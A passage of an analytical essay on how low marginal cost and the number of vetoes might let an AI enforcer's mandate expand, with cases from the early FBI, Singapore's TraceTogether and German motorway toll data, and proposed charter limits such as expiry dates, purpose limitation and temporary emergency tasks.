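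An AI enforcer with spare capacity could give a government a similar way around its opponents. A legislature controls an agency partly through its budget, because the agency can't do what it can't pay for. If a new task costs 1 instead of 60, the executive may not have to ask for money, and opponents lose a chance to refuse. Low cost has much less effect when the law requires a vote on the task itself, as it did for seatbelt cameras in New South Wales, because opponents can still object.

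Several principals may disagree. Suppose each state that shares control of an enforcer has a veto and accepts any proposed task with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others.

| Enforcer and principal | Tasks worth their cost | Chance that all agree | Tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency, one government | 140 | 80% | 112 |
| AI enforcer, one government | 199 | 80% | 159 |
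| AI enforcer, two powers | 199 | 64% | 127 |
| AI enforcer, five powers | 199 | 33% | 65 |

In this example, the number of vetoes matters more than the cost per task. The AI enforcer under five powers gains far fewer tasks than the human agency under one government, although each task costs it only one sixtieth as much. Scher and colleagues' draft gives control to a council that would start with only the United States and China, as in the third row.

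Real states, however, don't decide independently. Each may accept the others' tasks in return for its own, which is easier when no task costs much. The UN's "Christmas tree" mandates seem to grow partly this way. Although five members of the Security Council have vetoes, it accepted most of the tasks the Secretariat recommended. Vetoes may therefore slow a low-cost enforcer's growth less than the table suggests.

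The states may also fail to agree on an enforcer. Proposals for an international agency or monopoly over advanced AI face some of the same obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The alternative, an enforcer that answers to one state, could add tasks most easily, but other powers would also have the strongest reason to prevent it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China would not wait idly to accept America's dictates once the United States had achieved superintelligence.

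A shortage of worthwhile tasks could also limit expansion. In the example with 200 tasks, a sixtyfold fall in cost increases the number worth assigning by only 42 percent, from 140 to 199, because most were already worth assigning. The increase would be much larger if most possible tasks were minor. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and the number worth at least a given amount halves with every 20 units of value. At a cost of 60, 125 tasks are worth assigning. At a cost of 1, about 966 are, nearly eight times as many. If each task needed a separate AI enforcer at a cost of 6, about 812 would still be worth assigning.

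The second pattern is probably closer to the truth for law enforcement. Legal codes contain many minor offences that the authorities seldom pursue, so a principal need not invent new tasks to keep an enforcer busy. Demand could change, though, because people who tolerate a petty rule that nobody enforces may want to repeal it once every breach brings a fine. Kolt worries about the opposite effect, that bad rules would survive longer because perfect enforcement could end civil disobedience and people who wanted to challenge a law might be penalised before they could make their case in court.

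### Armies, police and central banks

Some human agencies, such as central banks, expand very easily, so it is too simple to compare an AI enforcer only with an average ministry. Foarta recounts that as the financial crisis grew, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was given the job of funding troubled institutions alongside the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The Federal Reserve had a high capacity to carry out financial policy, which Foarta compares to having large fixed costs and small marginal ones. It can also create the money it lends, so it doesn't need Congress to fund each new programme.

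In Foarta's model, a capable agency has a constant cost for each unit of a programme, while each additional unit costs a smaller, nimbler agency more than the last. Suppose the capable agency's cost is 10 per unit and the small one's is $g^2$ for $g$ units. A programme of 4 units would cost 40 through the capable agency and 16 through the small one, but a programme of 20 units would cost 200 and 400. The capable agency therefore attracts large programmes even when it has a small rival. The model concerns the size of a programme rather than the number of tasks, but it suggests that low marginal cost can draw work to an established agency even without AI.

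Cost was only part of the reason. Voters had turned against the bailouts, partly because they suspected that the government was rewarding banks with political connections. Moving the work to the Federal Reserve, which is more independent of the president, helped reduce that suspicion. In Foarta's model, voters re-elect a politician only if he gives the independent agency more money than he would choose to, and the agency keeps the larger role for a long time. An AI enforcer might gain tasks in the same way if voters thought it impartial. If they saw it as a tool of whoever was in power, the same mechanism would send tasks elsewhere.

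A police force is even easier to expand on paper. A legislature can create a new crime without spending anything, and the police can then enforce it, although they may rarely do so. An AI enforcer could hardly be given new tasks more easily than this, but it would carry out more of them. Police in New South Wales had the power to enforce the seatbelt law for decades, yet the cameras issued about twelve times as many fines a year as the police had.

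Soldiers, like a general-purpose AI, can do many kinds of work. Governments use them to rescue flood victims, guard buildings and replace striking workers. In peacetime the government is already paying their wages, so an extra task may cost little. But soldiers can't be in two places at once, and a war would call them away from their other duties. They also come from the population they might have to act against. An automated force would have no ties to that population, and it could add machines more easily than an army can train recruits.

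The claim that an AI enforcer is more likely to expand than any human agency is therefore too strong if it refers to the formal list of tasks, but more plausible if it refers to the tasks the enforcer actually carries out. A central bank can expand without a larger budget, but its work stays close to finance. Police have a broad mandate but too few officers to enforce all of it, and soldiers may refuse orders. A general-purpose AI enforcer with its own means of intervention might have none of these limits.

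### When the answer is yes

Low cost makes an AI enforcer more likely to expand than a human agency if the new tasks need something that only this enforcer has, such as sensors that others can't use, a right to use force, or AI that nobody else may run. Its principal must also be small or united enough to agree on new tasks, and able to add them without a vote that opponents could block. A night watchman that answered to one government would probably meet both conditions. One that needed the consent of every major power would meet the first but might well fail the second. A text-screening model in an ordinary ministry would fail the first, because any other ministry could run the same model.

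## Can a new task be made costly again?

If a low price tempts principals to add tasks, the founders of an AI enforcer could raise it. How well this works depends on what it would cost the principal to give the task to another body. In the earlier example with 200 possible tasks, adding one to an existing AI enforcer cost the government 1, and founding a new AI enforcer cost 6. Suppose the founders attach an extra price of 10 to every addition, in money, delay or political effort. An addition now costs 11, so the government founds a new body for 6 instead. The existing enforcer gains no more tasks, but new bodies take on 194, only five fewer than the existing one would have gained without the extra price. To bring enforcement back to the 140 tasks that were worth giving to a human agency, the founders would need a price of about 59 that also applied to new bodies.

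If the enforcer forbids rivals, the government cannot switch to another, and 189 tasks are still worth adding at a price of 10. A small price may therefore be enough for an ordinary enforcer but far too low for a night watchman.

### Five ways to raise the price

| Way | Cost it raises | How a determined principal could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A large majority or a fresh treaty for each task | Agreeing on the rule | Put several tasks into one vote, read an old task more broadly, or change the voting rule first |
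| Expiry dates | Agreeing again at each renewal, and perhaps testing again | Renew the whole list at once |
| A separate budget for each task | Running the model, review and appeals | Move money between accounts |
| Purpose limitation in law | Getting the data | Amend the law, rely on a broader one, or get similar data elsewhere |
| Technical limits | Getting the data, or adapting the model | Replace the sensor or the model |

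The seven stages of adding a rule leave out the work of getting people to agree to it, which increases when the vote requires more than an ordinary majority. A government that controls its legislature can easily get an ordinary majority. In New South Wales, the seatbelt bill got through Parliament less than two months after ministers announced the plan. A larger majority or a treaty is harder to get, but states can trade their consent. Suppose two states each have a veto. The first gains 10 from task A and loses 4 from task B, and the second gains 10 from B and loses 4 from A. If they vote on the tasks separately, each state vetoes the task that the other wants. If they vote on both together, each gains 6 and both agree. Requiring a separate vote on each task makes such bargains harder, though the states could still promise each other their votes. A two-thirds requirement also has to cover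 its own repeal, because otherwise a simple majority could repeal it and then add the task.

With an expiry date, the principal has to pay the cost of agreement repeatedly. If a principal adds $A$ tasks in each period and renews a share $r$ of the old ones, the list grows towards

$$N = \frac{A}{1-r}$$

If a principal adds ten new tasks every five years and renews 80 percent of the existing ones, the list levels off at 50 tasks. At 95 percent it levels off at 200, and at 100 percent it keeps growing. The UN mission in South Sudan suggests that renewal rates can be high even when money is short, since the Security Council kept all four of the mission's areas of work in 2026.

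A separate budget does little by itself to restrain new tasks, because running one more rule can cost so little. It has more effect if each task must also pay part of the fixed cost. In the weapons body example, charging the AI training task for half the infrastructure would raise its price from 5 to 55. But the government has already paid for the infrastructure, so a finance minister might call the charge artificial and drop it.

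Courts can sometimes enforce such a separation. A German appeals court ruled that the truck tolls set for 2016 to 2020 were partly unlawful because the government had included the cost of traffic police, according to the news agency report *Lkw-Maut teilweise rechtswidrig*. Under EU rules, the toll could recover only the costs of building, running, maintaining and extending the roads. The government had also included some costs of general crime-fighting, which the judges thought impossible to separate properly from the costs of policing traffic. An AI enforcer's accounts would be at least as hard to divide, since the same sensors and chips might serve every task.

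Purpose limitation is a legal rule that data or powers given for one purpose may not serve another. *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains the rule's constitutional basis. The Federal Constitutional Court recognises a right to decide how others use one's personal data, so a state that collects such data by compulsion must define the purpose precisely and may not stockpile the data for purposes it has yet to decide.

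Ordinary purpose limitation makes a new task harder to justify but does not rule it out. According to a Bundestag paper's summary of the court's position, an authority may reuse data from an intrusive investigation beyond the original case if it stays within the same field of work, protects the same interests and pursues the same offences. It may also use the data for a different purpose if further conditions are met.

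Technical limits work only if the equipment is limited to its original task. The New South Wales cameras that detect drivers using phones also photographed seatbelts, and a camera that recorded less would have made seatbelt enforcement more expensive to add. Deleting data quickly helps too, because a later law cannot give access to records that no longer exist. A specialised model is a weaker barrier than specialised sensors, because the owner of a classifier like Llama Guard could download a model that applies written policies, while replacing thousands of sensors could take years. Apple went furthest, by abandoning its photo scanner before anybody could add to the list of images it would detect.

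### The Secret Service in 1908

In the early 1900s, the US Justice Department had no permanent detectives. It borrowed them from the Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, and they reported to the Secret Service's chief. Charles Bonaparte, who became attorney general in 1907, complained that he knew little about what they did and had imperfect control over their expenses. According to *The Birth of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, he asked Congress for a force of his own, first in his annual report and then in person in January 1908.

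Congress instead ended the loans of agents in a spending act of 27 May 1908. At the hearings, Representative Walter Smith had condemned a general system of government espionage, and Representative John Fitzgerald had warned of a federal secret police, according to RealClearHistory's *How the FBI Was Founded* (2021). The history website Bunk points to a less principled motive, as two lawmakers had gone to jail after investigations by borrowed agents.

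Two months later, on 26 July, Bonaparte put a new force of special agents under his department's chief examiner. Ten of them were former Secret Service employees by the FBI's account, while Bunk counts eight among 31 agents. In his 1908 report, reproduced in the FBI's *Historical Documents from the Bureau's Founding*, Bonaparte called the step "involuntary" but its results moderately satisfactory. He also told officials to check whether one of the department's own agents was free before paying anyone else to investigate, which made the new force the default choice for later work.

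The ban stopped the Justice Department from using Secret Service agents, but it did not stop the detective work, because a new force was cheap to found. Skilled people account for much of a detective agency's cost, and Bonaparte could hire the same men he had been borrowing. RealClearHistory rejects the common charge that he defied Congress. If that is right, Congress had limited what one agency could do for others, not how much detecting the government did. Lawmakers who feared a federal secret police still helped bring about a permanent detective force that became the FBI.

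### Singapore's contact-tracing data

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Singapore's TraceTogether system recorded which users had been near one another, so that health officials could warn people who might have caught the virus. According to a speech by the opposition Workers' Party (2021), several ministers gave blanket assurances from at least mid-2020 that the data would be used only for this purpose.

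On 4 January 2021, a minister of state told Parliament that the police could obtain any data, including TraceTogether data, for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Nobody had voted to give the system this second use, which needed no new law because a general police power already covered the records. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, later said he had forgotten about the code when he gave his assurances.

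On 8 January, Singapore's government admitted in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) that it had been wrong not to mention the code, and promised a law. Parliament passed it on 2 February. Police and other agencies may no longer use the code, or any other written law, to obtain the contact tracing data, except for seven categories of serious offence. These include murder, kidnapping, rape and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty, according to an infographic from the government programme Smart Nation Singapore. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) said that prosecutors could not use the data for a minor offence, even if the charge had begun as a serious one.

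The law therefore gave the police less access than they had before it passed, but more than ministers had originally promised. It also gave the extra use a firmer basis, because Parliament had now explicitly approved police access for the seven categories.

### German motorway tolls

Germany charges heavy lorries for using its motorways. The operator, Toll Collect, records each lorry's number plate and route, and roadside checks can add a photograph and the driver's name. Police could use these records to reconstruct a lorry's movements.

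The act originally allowed use of the data only for the toll and its enforcement. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a local court in Gummersbach still ordered the seizure of toll data in August 2003, after somebody stole a lorry with a Toll Collect device. The judge interpreted the restriction narrowly in light of the code of criminal procedure. The federal data protection commissioner then asked for clarification, and in 2004 the Bundestag added a sentence that rules out any transfer, use or seizure of the data under other laws.

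The wording mattered the next year, when prosecutors were investigating a driver who had used his lorry to kill somebody. General data protection law would have let them obtain the records, but the toll act took precedence because it was more specific and more recent. Critics demanded a change to the law. In *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, the civil liberties group Humanistische Union reported that an interior minister was preparing a bill to lift the purpose limit, and objected that the Bundestag had approved the toll system only on condition that the limit applied. Similar demands followed the murder of an 18-year-old schoolgirl in Kassel, which the group addressed in *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*.

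The ban has outlasted the original act, which an act of 2011 replaced. Toll Collect's *Data protection*, written under the newer act, says that the company uses the data only for billing and that the law strictly prohibits passing them on. Toll-related uses of the data have grown, however. A government bill, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2021), included provisions on using toll data as evidence in cases of unpaid tolls and fines, and for statistics.

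Engineering costs would do little to keep the police from using toll data. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) puts the one-off cost of a new data link between toll operators and the federal logistics office at about €430,000, since the two already exchange data automatically. A link to the police might cost a similar amount. The same bill would let drivers pay through a phone app that reports to the operator every five to ten minutes, which would make the records more useful to investigators. The drafters thought this collection needed an act of parliament, not just a ministerial order. The law therefore makes it harder to collect new data as well as to share them.

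Some police forces have other sources of data. *Deutsche Polizei nutzt offenbar rechtswidrig Databroker*, a 2026 investigation by netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, found that state criminal police in Brandenburg and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern had obtained data from commercial brokers. Authorities in nine other states refused to answer. The Brandenburg police would not give details, so it is unclear whether their data includes phone locations. The practice may have nothing to do with the toll ban.

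### What the lasting limits had in common

In all three countries the legislature set the lasting limit with a statute that closed a particular route. Congress ended the loan of agents, and the Bundestag and Singapore's Parliament barred access under other laws. The earlier German clause and the Singaporean assurances had stated a purpose but had not addressed the code of criminal procedure, which prevailed. An AI enforcer's charter could fail in the same way if it listed the permitted tasks but left courts, police or emergency authorities with general powers to use the enforcer's records.

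The people who wanted the extra use also could not remove the limit alone. Bonaparte needed Congress, and German interior ministers needed the Bundestag. This protection is weaker in Singapore, where the governing party has a large majority and could probably change the law as quickly as it passed it.

None of the limits relied on making the task technically difficult, and none removed the demand for it. They could keep one body or one set of records out of a task, as a narrow mandate requires, but a principal who wanted the task done could still seek another body or other records.

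Three cases show very little about how often such limits work. Even if half of all limits failed, three chosen at random would all hold one time in eight, and these three were not chosen at random, because histories tend to feature memorable limits. Illinois also had a statute, but its licence-plate data still reached a federal agency. The German and Singaporean laws govern access to records, and the American one governed the loan of staff, so none of them tested a list of tasks for an enforcer that acts by itself. The German limit may also have held more because of the constitution's protection of personal data than because of the toll act's wording.

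### If a new threat appears

A list of tasks that is hard to change could be dangerous, because nobody can list an invention of the kind Bostrom fears before it exists. If every major power had a veto, one of them could block the new task or demand large concessions in return for its consent, perhaps because it owned the dangerous technology.

People make the same objection about ordinary crime. Balakrishnan said it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021). The Wissenschaftliche Dienste thought the German ban might raise constitutional doubts if toll data were the only way to solve a capital crime, since the state also has a duty to protect its citizens. They suggested the Bundestag consider aligning the toll act with the exceptions in general data protection law.

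A formal procedure can be quick when people agree. Singapore's Parliament passed its law 28 days after ministers told it that police use would be limited to serious offences. But that was one government with a large majority, and rival powers would probably take much longer to decide whether to extend a world enforcer's mandate.

The founders could reduce the delay by allowing temporary additions. For example, a simple majority could add a task for ninety days, after which it would lapse unless a larger majority confirmed it. Adding a permanent task would still be difficult. A principal might declare one emergency after another, so the charter would have to forbid a second temporary term for the same task. If a real threat lasted longer than ninety days and one power still refused to confirm the task, this ban would cause the harm the critics fear.

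The charter could also require evidence that nobody else can deal with the threat. The German case shows why this test is useful, because demands for toll data followed shocking crimes, but the research service found too little evidence that the data were the only way to solve the 2005 killing. The test would rule out new tasks for most ordinary crimes but might allow one for a new kind of weapon.

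Another possibility is to define the listed tasks by the harm to prevent, such as the release of any agent that could kill millions, rather than by the methods known today. The enforcer could then act against a new pathogen without an amendment. But broader wording is easier for a principal to stretch, and the open-ended contracts of international organisations seem to carry the same risk.

A rigid list of tasks matters less if another body can take on a new threat, as the Justice Department's own detectives took over the work of borrowed agents in 1908. If the enforcer forbids rivals, there may be no such body. Its founders would have the strongest reason to make new tasks hard to add, but a delay would also harm them most, so they would have the greatest need for the emergency procedure.
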